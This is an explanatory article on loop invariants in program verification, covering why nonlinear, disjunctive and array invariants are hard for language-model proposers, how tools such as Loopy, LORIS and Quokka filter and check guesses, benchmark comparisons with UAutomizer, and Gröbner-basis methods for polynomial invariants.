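# Loop invariants that language models find hard to guess: nonlinear, disjunctive and quantified array invariants

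## What a loop invariant must do, and three kinds that are hard to guess

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that is true each time execution reaches the head of a particular loop. Program verification, which proves programs correct for every possible input, depends on such statements because a loop may run any number of times and a proof cannot go through the iterations one by one. The idea goes back to Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control. Two years later, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* turned the idea into the rule for loops that verifiers still use.

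For decades, people wrote invariants by hand or derived them with symbolic algorithms. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models to guess them. The guesses have failed most often on polynomial equations, on statements that need an "or" because the loop changes its behaviour midway, and on statements about every element of an array.

Hoare's rule concerns a loop of the form "while B do S". B is the guard, the condition under which the loop goes round once more, and S is the body. The proof starts from a precondition P, which holds before the loop, and has to arrive at a postcondition Q, which should hold after it. A statement I makes the proof work if it meets three conditions:

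- Initiation: P implies I, so the statement holds on entry.
- Preservation: if I and B are both true and the body runs once, I is true again afterwards.
- Sufficiency: I and the negation of B together imply Q.

Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, explain the conditions on a loop that moves the value n from x to y one unit at a time:

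```
// before the loop: n ≥ 0, x = n, y = 0
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - 1;
    y = y + 1;
}
// to prove: y = n
```

Their invariant is x + y = n and x ≥ 0. Initiation holds because x = n, y = 0 and n ≥ 0 on entry. For preservation, if the invariant and the guard x > 0 hold before an iteration, the new sum is (x − 1) + (y + 1), which is still n. Since x is an integer above 0, it is at least 1, so the new value x − 1 is at least 0. For sufficiency, the guard is false at exit, so x ≤ 0. Together with x ≥ 0, this gives x = 0, so y = n.

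The proof needs both clauses of this invariant, where a clause is one of the statements joined by "and". Without x ≥ 0, the exit condition implies only x ≤ 0, and the values x = −1, y = 1, n = 0 satisfy both that condition and x + y = n even though y differs from n. The clause x + y = n is needed because it is the only one that relates y to n.

If a statement is true when the loop starts (initiation), and each run of the body that starts with it true ends with it true (preservation), then by induction it is true after any number of iterations, as Furia, Meyer and Velder explain in *Loop invariants* (2012). Hoare acknowledged that the rule does not show whether the loop ever stops. Verifiers usually prove termination separately, using a quantity that decreases in every iteration and cannot decrease forever. In the example, that quantity is x.

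### True versus inductive

A statement can be true every time execution reaches the loop head and still fail preservation. Furia and Meyer (2009), in *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions*, give an example in which x starts at 1 and each iteration replaces x by −x. Since x is only ever 1 or −1, x ≥ −1 always holds. But preservation concerns every state that satisfies the statement, including states the program never reaches. The value x = 5 satisfies x ≥ −1, and one iteration turns it into −5, which does not. A statement that passes both initiation and preservation is inductive, and this is what verification researchers normally mean by a loop invariant. In this loop, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 is inductive. It is easier to prove than x ≥ −1 because it rules out more values of x.

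In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley gives a loop whose missing clause is easy to find. Both x and y start at 1, and each iteration adds 1 to x and the old value of x to y. y ≥ 1 is always true, but it is not inductive, because from x = −1 and y = 1 a single iteration gives y = 0. The program never reaches x = −1, but y ≥ 1 does not rule it out. The clause x ≥ 0 does. It is inductive by itself, and y ≥ 1 is inductive once x ≥ 0 is assumed. Bradley then changes the body so that each iteration adds the old y to x and the old x to y. Now neither clause is inductive alone, but their conjunction is.

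This kind of dependence is common. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invariant as typically an ordered sequence of lemmas, where the proof of a later lemma may rely on earlier ones. A good clause can therefore fail the check because it relies on another clause that nobody has guessed yet.

### Finding an invariant and checking one

A tool can often check a candidate automatically. Each of the three conditions is an implication, and the tool can pass its negation to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data. For preservation in the loop above, the solver looks for integers with x + y = n, x ≥ 0 and x > 0 for which (x − 1) + (y + 1) differs from n or x − 1 is negative. There are none, so the condition holds for all states. When such values do exist, the solver can return them as a counterexample,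 a set of concrete variable values with which the candidate violates one of the conditions.

The formulas in this example belong to a decidable logic, which means that some algorithm always reaches the right answer. Richer invariants can fall outside any such logic. For example, *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) gives an undecidability proof for invariants that combine "for all" with "there exists".

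Finding an invariant is undecidable in general, even when everything is restricted to linear arithmetic. *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants* (Shoham, 2018) starts with a small program that has two loops. The program takes a positive integer x, computes x² in a variable y₁ by adding x to it x times, computes 2x² in y₂ by adding x to it 2x times, and asserts that y₂ = 2y₁. Every line of the program is linear and the assertion is correct, but no linear invariant proves it.

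When the first loop ends, the possible states include x = 2 with y₁ = 4, x = 4 with y₁ = 16, and so on for every even x. A linear invariant, even one that contains "or", has finitely many cases, so at least one case must hold in two of these states. Because that case is made of linear inequalities, it also holds at their midpoint. For x = 2 and x = 4, the midpoint is x = 3 with y₁ = 10, a state the program never reaches. From there, the second loop adds 3 six times and ends with y₂ = 18, but the assertion requires 20, so the invariant can't prove the assertion. The same is true for any other pair.

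Shoham then runs this program alongside an arbitrary counter machine, a simple model of a computer, and shows that the combination has a linear invariant exactly when the machine halts. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary machine halts, so none can tell whether the invariant exists. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proves the corresponding result for convex polyhedra, the sets described by linear inequalities joined only by "and". This result needs only six numerical variables.

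Monniaux also notes that, because a solver can check each candidate of this kind, a program could list them all and would eventually find a suitable one if any exists. If none exists, the program would run forever, and even if one does, the search could take an extremely long time. The order in which a tool tries candidates therefore matters a great deal in practice, and a language model trained on many programs and proofs is one way to try the likely ones early.

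Symbolic methods narrow the search by restricting the form of the answer. Some use a template, a formula of fixed shape with unknown coefficients or parts, and solve for the unknowns. For his first loop, Bradley uses the template ax + by + c ≥ 0. The finished clause must exclude the counterexample x = −1, y = 1, so −a + b + c < 0. Initiation and preservation add further constraints. The values a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 satisfy all of these constraints and give the clause x ≥ 0. Once the template is fixed, it often becomes decidable whether a suitable invariant exists. Monniaux lists several such cases but warns that the general algorithms behind them do not scale.

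The other device is the abstract domain, a restricted family of formulas in which an analysis computes an over-approximation of the reachable states, a set that contains all of them and perhaps others. The classic example is intervals, which give each variable a lower and an upper bound. Intervals can express x ≥ 0 but not x + y = n. Convex polyhedra can express both, but the usual analyses over them are heuristic and may miss a suitable invariant even when the domain contains one.

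### Proposer and checker

Most tools that use language models divide the work between a proposer, which guesses candidate invariants, and a checker, which tests them against the three conditions. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes the simplest version. A prompt asks the model for loop invariants that help prove the program's assertion, and Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, generates the initiation and preservation conditions for each candidate the model returns. Kamath and colleagues also used Frama-C, with three SMT solvers as its backend.

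If the model guesses wrongly, the checker rejects the candidate and the tool loses some time. The tool is still sound, however poor the guesses are, because it accepts a program only after all three conditions have passed. The model also can't make the task easier by changing what must be proved. Furia and Meyer point out that a tool which infers a program's specification from its code risks proving only that the code does what it does. Inferring loop invariants avoids this circularity because the precondition and postcondition are supplied from outside and stay fixed.

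Soundness does depend on the checker, including its model of the programming language. For instance, the example from Kamath and colleagues uses unbounded integers, whereas machine integers can overflow.

A failed search is much weaker evidence. The program may violate its postcondition, the proposer may have missed the right invariant, or the proposer may have found it and the solver could not confirm it. The tool in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports "unknown" when it runs out of attempts.

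A rejected candidate can guide the next guess. Fan and colleagues sort counterexamples by the condition that failed. When initiation fails, the counterexample is a state that the next candidate must admit. When sufficiency fails, it is a state that the next candidate must exclude, such as x = −1, y = 1, n = 0 for the bare equation x + y = n. When preservation fails, it is a pair of states, one before and one after an iteration. The next candidate may either exclude the earlier state or admit both, and the pair alone does not show which response is right. In Bradley's loop, the right response to x = −1 is to exclude it. But if the candidate is y = 0 for the loop that counts x down, one counterexample is the step from x = 1, y = 0 to x = 0, y = 1 (with n = 1). The program does reach both of these states, so the next candidate must admit both.

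### Three classes outside linear inequalities

Linear inequalities joined by "and" are enough for the loop that counts x down, and researchers have worked for decades on using polyhedra to find invariants of this form. The invariants that models have found hardest to guess don't fit this form, for different reasons.

A polynomial invariant states that a polynomial in the program variables equals zero, or is at least zero. Hoare gave an example in 1969 for a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and while y ≤ r, each iteration subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y·q, which is nonlinear because it contains the product y·q. Each iteration preserves it because (r − y) + y·(q + 1) equals r + y·q. The invariant is hard to guess because its coefficients must be exactly right. For example, x = r + 2·y·q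 also holds on entry, but the first iteration breaks it for any nonzero y.

A disjunctive invariant needs "or", typically with one case for each phase of a multiphase loop, which is a loop whose branches make different iterations update the variables in different ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, use a loop of this type, slightly simplified here. Let x and w start at 0 and let z be positive. Each iteration adds 1 to x. It also adds 1 to w as long as x < z, and afterwards it subtracts 2 from w instead. With z = 10, w climbs to 10 and is back at 0 when x = 15. The relation between the variables is

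(x ≤ z and w = x) or (x ≥ z and w = 3z − 2x).

Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot capture it, by the same midpoint argument. If they allow both (x = 8, w = 8) and (x = 14, w = 2), they also allow (x = 11, w = 5), which never occurs. The proposer has to find how to split the invariant into cases, and each case must be strong enough to prove that the next one holds when the loop enters it.

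That second demand is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues derived an invariant by hand for the full version of the loop, which also allows z ≤ 0 and has a fourth variable y > z. Their invariant is true in every reachable state, but in the phase where x < z it requires only w ≥ 0, not w = x. The state x = 0, w = 5, z = 1, y = 2 therefore satisfies it, but one iteration leads to x = 1, w = 6, where the case for the next phase requires w = 1, so the invariant is not inductive. The invariant their tool finally returns includes w = x and is inductive.

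A quantified array invariant is a condition on every array element in a range of indices. Furia and Meyer give a loop that finds the maximum of an array A with n elements. An index i advances through the array, and a variable "result" holds the largest element so far. The invariant is that for all j with 1 ≤ j ≤ i, A[j] ≤ result. Each iteration moves i forward by one and replaces result with the new element if that element is larger, so the invariant holds for the longer range. When i reaches n, the range is the whole array.

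The array may have any length, so no fixed list of clauses about A[1], A[2] and so on could replace the "for all". The proposer must get both the property and the range right. In a second version of the same loop, Furia and Meyer increase i after the comparison instead of before it, so the range must end at i − 1. A candidate whose range ends at i still holds on entry, but after one iteration it covers an element that the loop has not yet examined.

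## How tools filter, combine and score a model's guesses

A language model rarely returns exactly the invariant that a proof needs. It usually returns a list of clauses, some right and some wrong, and often leaves out a clause that the proof needs. Rejecting the whole list would discard the correct clauses too, so most tools built since 2023 split it into individual clauses. The tools differ mainly in how they recombine the clauses and in what they send back to the model when the proof still fails.

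### Deleting clauses with Houdini

Kamath and colleagues built one of the early tools of this kind, Loopy, and tested it in 2023 on 469 C programs. Each program has one function, one loop, no arrays or pointers, and a true assertion. Loopy samples several answers from the model and passes each one to Frama-C. If Frama-C can't prove the assertion with any single answer, Loopy pools the clauses from all of them and runs Flanagan and Leino's 2001 Houdini algorithm on the pool.

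Houdini assumes that every clause in the pool holds at the loop head and then tests each one for initiation and preservation. It deletes the clauses that fail and repeats the tests with the rest. For the loop that counts x down from n while y counts up, suppose the pool contains x + y = n, x ≥ 0, y = 0 and y ≤ 1. All four hold on entry, so only the preservation test can remove any of them.

| Round | Clauses assumed | Clause that fails | An iteration that breaks it |
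|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y = n, x ≥ 0, y = 0, y ≤ 1 | y = 0 | y goes from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | x + y = n, x ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1 | y goes from 1 to 2 |
| 3 | x + y = n, x ≥ 0 | none | |

The clause y ≤ 1 survives the first round because Houdini still assumes y = 0, so one iteration can raise y to at most 1. Once y = 0 is gone, Houdini can no longer prove y ≤ 1 and removes it too. The two remaining clauses together form the invariant that proves this program correct.

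Four clauses have 16 subsets, but Houdini needs at most four checks, because every check that does not end the run removes at least one clause. If the solver answers every query, Houdini always ends with the largest inductive subset. Each clause in an inductive subset passes when the tool assumes only that subset, so it also passes when the tool assumes more clauses, and Houdini never deletes it. In practice, solvers do run out of time (Loopy gave them 3 seconds), and deleting a clause that the solver failed to confirm can cause other clauses to be deleted too.

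Houdini can only keep or delete whole clauses. Kamath and colleagues show why this matters with a loop whose second variable has no initial value:

```
// before the loop: x = 1, y has any value
while (x <= 10) {
    y = 10 - x;
    x = x + 1;
}
// to prove: y < 10
```

After every iteration, y = 11 − x. GPT-4 found this equation, but Houdini deletes it because it does not hold on entry to the loop, where y can be anything. The proof needs "x = 1 or y = 11 − x", and the model has to write this as a single clause. Houdini would delete both halves if they were separate clauses, because x = 1 fails after one iteration and y = 11 − x fails on entry.

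GPT-4 eventually did so during repair, which follows when Houdini fails. The repair prompt identifies the clauses that have syntax errors or are not inductive and includes instructions to return a corrected list. That list then goes through Frama-C and Houdini again. On the fourth attempt, GPT-4 returned "x = 1 or y = 10 − x + 1" and a second clause of the same form.

With 15 samples per program, GPT-4 gave at least one complete and correct answer for 293 of the 469 programs. Pooling the clauses and running Houdini raised this to 383, so for 90 programs the model had produced every clause needed, but never in a single answer free of incorrect ones. When Loopy used the same 15 model calls for 8 samples and up to 7 repairs, it solved 398. Without Houdini, a bare request for invariants solved 237 programs, compared with 293 for a longer prompt that explained what an invariant is and suggested,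 among other things, adding bounds for every variable. These results are three years old, but it is still relevant that 44 of the 71 programs Loopy failed to solve need an "or" in the invariant.

### Assembling clauses with "and" and "or"

Two later tools, LaM4Inv (2024) and Clause2Inv (2025), do more of the assembly themselves. According to *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, which uses both as baselines, LaM4Inv filters the clauses in the model's answers with bounded model checking and combines the remaining ones into a candidate invariant. Bounded model checking unrolls a loop k times, for a fixed k, and uses a solver to search for a violation within those iterations. In the countdown loop, it refutes y = 0 after one iteration and y ≤ 1 after two.

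Unlike Houdini's filter, this one can keep false clauses. The clause y ≤ 1000 passes a check of ten iterations even though it is false for large n, so whatever passes the filter still has to meet the three conditions. Bounded model checking tests only whether a clause is true in the first k iterations, so a clause can pass without being inductive. The filter therefore keeps a true clause such as y ≥ 1 in Bradley's loop, even when the model has not yet guessed the clause it depends on. Houdini would delete y ≥ 1 from any pool that lacks that other clause. If the combined candidate fails the full check, LaM4Inv sends the model the SMT solver's counterexample and requests another answer.

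Clause2Inv prompts the model for atomic clauses, such as single equations and inequalities, and combines them with "and" and "or". For the loop above, the model would only have to supply x = 1 and x + y = 11, and the tool could join them. This makes the search larger. Four unrelated atomic clauses allow 166 logically different combinations of this kind, compared with the 16 subsets that Houdini would choose from, and five clauses allow 7,579. Counterexamples rule out many of these combinations. When the available clauses are not enough, the tool also sends the counterexamples to the model and requests new clauses.

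### Returning the mistake in the model's proof

A counterexample shows that a candidate invariant fails, but not where the model's reasoning went wrong. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* introduces LORIS, a tool that looks for the error in the reasoning. The paper's example is a loop that runs m times, with a counter j that starts at 1. Each iteration unpredictably adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it, and the program asserts that −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end.

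GPT-4o guessed −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1 and j ≥ 1. Both clauses are inductive, but they do not imply the assertion, because they allow j to be far larger than m at exit. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the first clause with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which is the assertion itself. The loop does not preserve this clause, because one more iteration can take a from m to m + 1.

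LORIS proceeds as follows:

1. It picks one condition that Frama-C could not prove, here sufficiency, and prompts the model for a step-by-step proof of it in ordinary language.
2. A separate session with the model translates each step into a logical implication. GPT-4o's proof passed from "j > m at exit" to "j = m + 1", which becomes "if j > m, then j = m + 1".
3. An SMT solver checks the implication. This one is false, since j could be m + 2.
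4. The next prompt points to the false step and requests new invariants. GPT-4o then added the missing clause j ≤ m + 1 and kept the others.

The solver also checks that the premise of each step follows from what came before. After checking a step, LORIS adds its conclusion to the known facts even if it was wrong, so that one mistake does not make every later step look wrong. LORIS does not check the overall structure of the proof, such as whether a case split covers every case.

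The researchers compared 108 translated steps from ten runs with GPT-4.1 against the original text and judged 90 of them faithful. A bad translation can give the model misleading advice, but Frama-C still checks the final invariant.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, most of them with linear invariants. For 305 of these, the model's first answer was right in at least one of five runs. LORIS solved the other 140 only with feedback. Adding LaM4Inv's method of collecting clauses by bounded model checking raised the average success rate only from 93.1% to 93.6%, whereas Houdini had added 90 programs for GPT-4. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but reassembling clauses seems to add little once a stronger model receives precise feedback. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, it did reduce the amount of text that the model read and wrote by about a quarter.

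### Trying simple facts before calling a model

VerIbmc, a tool by Pirzada and colleagues, calls a model only when methods that take less computation fail. ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, first tries to verify the program without any invariant, and it also checks the model's guesses. VerIbmc runs on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so a company can verify its code without sending it to an outside provider.

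If ESBMC reaches no verdict, VerIbmc lists every comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant, using the six relations <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. The loop with x and an uninitialised y has two variables and three constants (0, 1 and 10), so there are at most 6 × (2² + 2 × 3) = 60 comparisons. ESBMC tests each one and classifies it as provable, disprovable or undecided. Here it proves x ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0, which are not enough to prove the assertion.

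VerIbmc prompts the model only then, and the prompt includes all three lists. In Pirzada and colleagues' example, the model answers "y = 0 and (x = 1 or y + x = 11)". The whole formula fails because of y = 0, so VerIbmc splits it at the "and" and tests the parts. It discards y = 0 and adds "x = 1 or y + x = 11" to the provable facts, which together prove the program correct. VerIbmc does not split the clause containing the "or", so the model must again supply the "or".

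VerIbmc tests these parts one at a time, whereas Houdini assumes all of them together. Testing them separately loses clauses that are inductive only together, such as x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 in Bradley's second loop. Houdini would keep both. VerIbmc tests the complete answer before splitting it, so it would find the pair only if the model's answer included both clauses and passed as a whole.

The three lists are also the only feedback that VerIbmc's standard version passes from one round to the next. Pirzada and colleagues tried adding ESBMC's counterexamples to the prompt, but they did not help and often made the results worse, especially with smaller models. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the model lose track of relevant information. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv rely on counterexample feedback, so its value may depend on the model and on what else the prompt contains.

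The symbolic search solved 75 of 499 programs without any call to a model. Pirzada and colleagues also compared the full pipeline with a reduced version that skips this search and accepts a model's answer only as a whole. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 307 programs with the reduced version and 342 with the full pipeline. The strongest, GPT-OSS-120B, went from 428 to 431. Part of the gain comes from splitting and filtering the model's answers, which the reduced version also omits. The full pipeline's figures are also the best of three runs, so a difference of three programs means little. On Code2Inv, a suite of 133 small programs that many earlier tools used, GPT-OSS-120B solved 127 with either version.

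### Testing whether a guess helps a verifier

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) questions whether all this processing is still necessary as models improve. The tool takes one invariant from the model, does not try to repair it, and measures whether it helps UAutomizer, a verifier that can also find invariants by itself. UAutomizer is a symbolic tool with a long record in SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers.

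Quokka runs two queries in parallel. In the first, UAutomizer tries to prove that the guess is always true at the chosen point in the program. In the second, it assumes the guess at that point and tries to prove the original assertion. If both proofs succeed, the program is correct. If UAutomizer finds that the assertion fails even under the assumption, the program is wrong, because an assumption can only remove executions. All other outcomes are inconclusive.

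Wei and colleagues illustrate the second query with a program that asserts x ≠ 700. The guess x > 0 is true but does not help prove the assertion, since it allows x = 700. The guess that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 is enough to prove it, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

A guess that passes both queries does not have to be inductive, because UAutomizer can find missing supporting clauses while it proves the guess. Frama-C only checks the clauses it receives, so in Loopy and LORIS the model has to supply every supporting clause. The model's task is therefore easier in Quokka than in the other tools, and Quokka's count of "correct invariants" includes some that Frama-C would reject as incomplete.

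Wei and colleagues include the model's response time in every measurement, so a guess has to arrive quickly to be useful. GPT-5.2 took about 1 second per program on average and o3 about 8. On 866 programs, telling GPT-5.2 to reason step by step reduced the number of verified invariants from 710 to 639, while showing it two worked examples raised the number to 764.

### What counts as solved

The headline figures for these tools are calculated in different ways. LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs (96.7%) in at least one of five runs, but its average success rate across all 2,300 runs was 93.1%. A program solved in only one of its five runs counts fully towards the first figure but only one fifth towards the second, so the average is more useful to someone who plans to run the tool once.

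The choice of measure can change which tool ranks first. The table gives results from *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. For each tool, it lists how many of the 460 programs were solved in at least one of five runs, then the average success rate. Each run was limited to 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

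| Model | LORIS | LaM4Inv | Clause2Inv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 445 (93.1%) | 414 (84.6%) | 409 (84.9%) |
| o4-mini | 435 (89.2%) | 387 (74.3%) | 414 (85.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 431 (81.9%) | 397 (76.0%) | 408 (82.6%) |

With GPT-4o-mini, LORIS solved 23 more programs than Clause2Inv but had a slightly lower average. The researchers attribute this to Clause2Inv's simpler request for atomic clauses. They argue that a weak model can produce such clauses reliably, which gives steady success on easy programs, but that the clauses are not enough for the harder invariants.

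The choice of benchmark suite also matters. In their own evaluations, LaM4Inv solved 309 of the same 316 programs and Clause2Inv solved 312, which left almost no room for improvement. The LORIS evaluation therefore added harder programs.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS took an average of 55.9 seconds per solved program and Clause2Inv took 12.4 seconds. These averages leave out failed runs, so a tool that solves only the easy programs will look fast.

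Time limits have an even larger effect when a tool with a model competes against a symbolic verifier. Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer on the suites that the makers of Loopy and LaM4Inv had used, and counted the programs solved within each limit:

| Suite | Tool | 10 s | 100 s | 300 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv (316 programs) | LaM4Inv | 144 | 286 | 295 | 299 |
| | UAutomizer | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
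| Loopy (469 programs) | Loopy | 0 | 133 | 353 | 403 |
| | UAutomizer | 372 | 403 | 411 | 413 |

At 10 seconds, UAutomizer is far ahead on both suites. At 600 seconds, it ties with LaM4Inv and leads Loopy by ten programs. Kamath and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that UAutomizer solved more programs than Loopy, 430 against 398. But Loopy solved 31 programs that UAutomizer did not, so running both tools would have solved 461 of the 469.

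Wei and colleagues also measure speed-up, the time that UAutomizer needs alone divided by the time it needs with the model's guess. On programs that UAutomizer can solve within 30 seconds, o3 gave a correct invariant 39.8% of the time, but only 28.3% of its guesses made verification faster. The average speed-up was 1.37 for those guesses and 1.09 over all the programs. With 16 guesses per program, all checked in parallel, the share of correct invariants rose to 50.4% and the overall speed-up to 1.12. Correct invariants can save much more time than o3's guesses did on average. When Wei and colleagues gave UAutomizer the invariants that it had itself found earlier, on 100 other programs, it ran 1.86 times as fast.

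### Two verdicts on UAutomizer

The first version of *Quokka*, which called its benchmark InvBench, used 226 programs and concluded in 2025 that tools built on language models did not yet offer significant advantages over other verifiers. On the harder 113 programs, with a limit of 600 seconds, UAutomizer solved all 113, LEMUR solved 73, Loopy solved 50 and LaM4Inv solved none. LEMUR is a 2024 tool in which a model proposes invariants to UAutomizer. Wei and colleagues suspect that LaM4Inv depends on undocumented preparation of the programs.

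The selection of programs favours UAutomizer. Wei and colleagues wanted to measure speed-ups, so they used only programs that UAutomizer can solve, which meant no other tool could solve more. LEMUR's developers had instead chosen 47 programs that UAutomizer cannot solve within 600 seconds, and LEMUR solved 19 of them. For a fairer comparison, Wei and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 programs that UAutomizer had failed to solve, and LEMUR solved 12. The first version's negative conclusion therefore holds for programs that UAutomizer can solve, but on other programs a model can sometimes find a proof that the symbolic search misses.

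The 2026 version uses 866 programs from SV-COMP and newer models, and its conclusion is more favourable. The abstract of *Quokka* in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims that the tool "consistently outperforms prior LLM-based verifiers". Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to the tool's simplicity. Of the 353 programs that Quokka solves and LEMUR does not, 129 have several loops. For these, LEMUR has to search through many combinations of candidate invariants and places to put them. Quokka has the model choose a single invariant at one place.

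Outperforming other tools that use models is a weaker claim than outperforming UAutomizer, and the comparison with UAutomizer depends on the time limit. At 60 seconds, GPT-5.2's guesses led to proofs of 681 programs, including 21 that UAutomizer could not solve alone in that time. At 500 seconds, they led to proofs of 710 programs, but UAutomizer could solve all but one of these alone within the limit. The guesses mostly speed up proofs that UAutomizer would have found anyway.

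The pattern was similar with ESBMC as the underlying verifier. GPT-5.2's guesses helped ESBMC solve 30 more programs with a 60-second limit but, as with UAutomizer, only one more with a 500-second limit.

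## Deriving polynomial equations with recurrences and Gröbner bases

Symbolic tools can compute many polynomial invariants without guessing. A standard example in this research is Cohen's cube program, which computes cubes using only addition:

```
// before the loop: m ≥ 0, n = 0, x = 0, y = 1, z = 6
while (n < m) {
    n = n + 1;
    x = x + y;
    y = y + z;
    z = z + 6;
}
// to prove: x = m³
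```

| Iterations | n | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 |

The variable y always holds the difference between the current cube and the next, and z holds the difference between the current y and the next.

### From recurrences to equations

Each assignment gives a recurrence, an equation that determines a variable's value after k + 1 iterations from the values after k. In this program every right-hand side uses values from before the iteration, because no line reads a variable that an earlier line has changed. Write zₖ for the value of z after k iterations, and likewise for the other variables. The recurrences can then be solved from the bottom line upwards:

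1. z₀ = 6 and zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + 6, so zₖ = 6k + 6.
2. y₀ = 1 and yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + 6k + 6, so yₖ = 1 + 6(1 + 2 + … + k) = 3k² + 3k + 1.
3. x₀ = 0 and xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 3k² + 3k + 1. The amount added is (k + 1)³ − k³, so xₖ = k³.

Since n counts the iterations, n = k. Replacing k by n gives the invariants x = n³, y = 3n² + 3n + 1 and z = 6n + 6.

If the program did not contain n, a tool could still eliminate k. The formula for z gives k = (z − 6)/6, and substituting this into the formula for y gives z² − 6z − 12y + 12 = 0, which resembles nothing in the program's text. The second row of the table satisfies this equation because 144 − 72 − 84 + 12 = 0.

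Bayarmagnai, Mohammadi and Prébet (2024), in *Algebraic Tools for Computing Polynomial Loop Invariants*, trace this approach back to a 1976 paper by Katz and Manna. Kovács's 2008 method applies it to P-solvable loops, in which the formula for each variable may contain exponentials such as 2ᵏ as well as powers of k. Exponentials need an extra step, because the tool must also find the polynomial relations between them. Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs*, give a loop that shows why this is useful:

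```
// before the loop: x = 3, y = 2
while (2y - x >= -2) {
    (x, y) = (10x - 8y, 6x - 4y);   // both at once
}
```

Each iteration multiplies x − y by 4 and 3x − 4y by 2. Both start at 1, so after k iterations x − y = 4ᵏ and 3x − 4y = 2ᵏ. Because 4ᵏ is the square of 2ᵏ, x − y = (3x − 4y)² is an invariant. This invariant also proves that the loop never ends. If v = 3x − 4y, then 2y − x = 2v² − v, which is never below −1/8, so the guard is always true.

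### Why the equations have to come together

The assertion in the cube program depends on x = n³, so a model might well guess only that equation. That equation alone fails preservation, because the state n = 0, x = 0, y = 5 satisfies it but one iteration leads to n = 1, x = 5, which violates it.

For x = n³ to hold after an iteration, x + y = (n + 1)³ must hold before it. This follows from x = n³ only if y = 3n² + 3n + 1. The equation for y depends in turn on z = 6n + 6, the only one of the three that is inductive alone. If a model guesses the equations for x and y but not the one for z, Houdini deletes both, even though they are correct. It first deletes the equation for y because z could be anything, and then deletes x = n³ because the equation for y is gone.

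A method that computes all the polynomial equations of a loop avoids this problem. If an equation holds in every reachable state, substituting the loop's updates into it gives an equation that also holds there, so the method has found that equation too. The complete set is therefore always inductive.

### Ideals and Gröbner bases

The complete set of equations is infinite, so these methods need a finite way to represent it. If two polynomials p and q equal zero in every reachable state, so does p + q, and so does p multiplied by any polynomial. An ideal is a set of polynomials that contains 0 and is closed under these two operations. The polynomials that equal zero in every reachable state therefore form an ideal, which *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (Müllner, Moosbrugger and Kovács, 2023) calls the invariant ideal of the loop.

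Hilbert's basis theorem guarantees that every ideal has a finite basis, a list of members that generates all the others through these operations. For the cube program, one basis is x − n³, y − 3n² − 3n − 1 and z − 6n − 6. The equation without n belongs to the same ideal, because

z² − 6z − 12y + 12 = (z + 6n)(z − 6n − 6) − 12(y − 3n² − 3n − 1).

A Gröbner basis lets us test membership without first finding multipliers like z + 6n. It depends on a monomial order, which ranks the products of variables that can occur in a polynomial. In the order x > y > z > n, any product containing x ranks above any product without x, and so on down the list. The leading term of a polynomial is its highest-ranked term. A basis is a Gröbner basis if the leading term of every nonzero polynomial in the ideal is a multiple of the leading term of some basis element.

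The basis above qualifies. Its leading terms are x, y and z, so only a polynomial in n alone could break the rule. The only such polynomial in the ideal is 0, since it would have to equal zero for every n = 0, 1, 2, ….

To test a polynomial, a tool divides it by the Gröbner basis. In this example, division amounts to replacing x by n³, y by 3n² + 3n + 1 and z by 6n + 6. For the equation without n, the remainder is

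(6n + 6)² − 6(6n + 6) − 12(3n² + 3n + 1) + 12 = 0,

so the polynomial is in the ideal. If its constant were 13 instead of 12, the remainder would be 1 and it would not be. With a Gröbner basis, the remainder doesn't depend on the order of the division steps, so a nonzero remainder settles the question. Some checkers can use this test to confirm preservation.

If we ignore the guard, the division also shows that the three equations imply every polynomial invariant of the loop. Dividing any such invariant leaves a remainder that contains only n and equals zero for every n the program reaches. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has only finitely many roots, so the remainder must be 0.

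A different order eliminates a variable. An elimination order for n ranks every product containing n above every product without it, as n > x > y > z does. Buchberger's algorithm can compute a Gröbner basis for any order, and for this one the result is equivalent to

- 6n = z − 6
- 216x = (z − 6)³
- 12y = z² − 6z + 12

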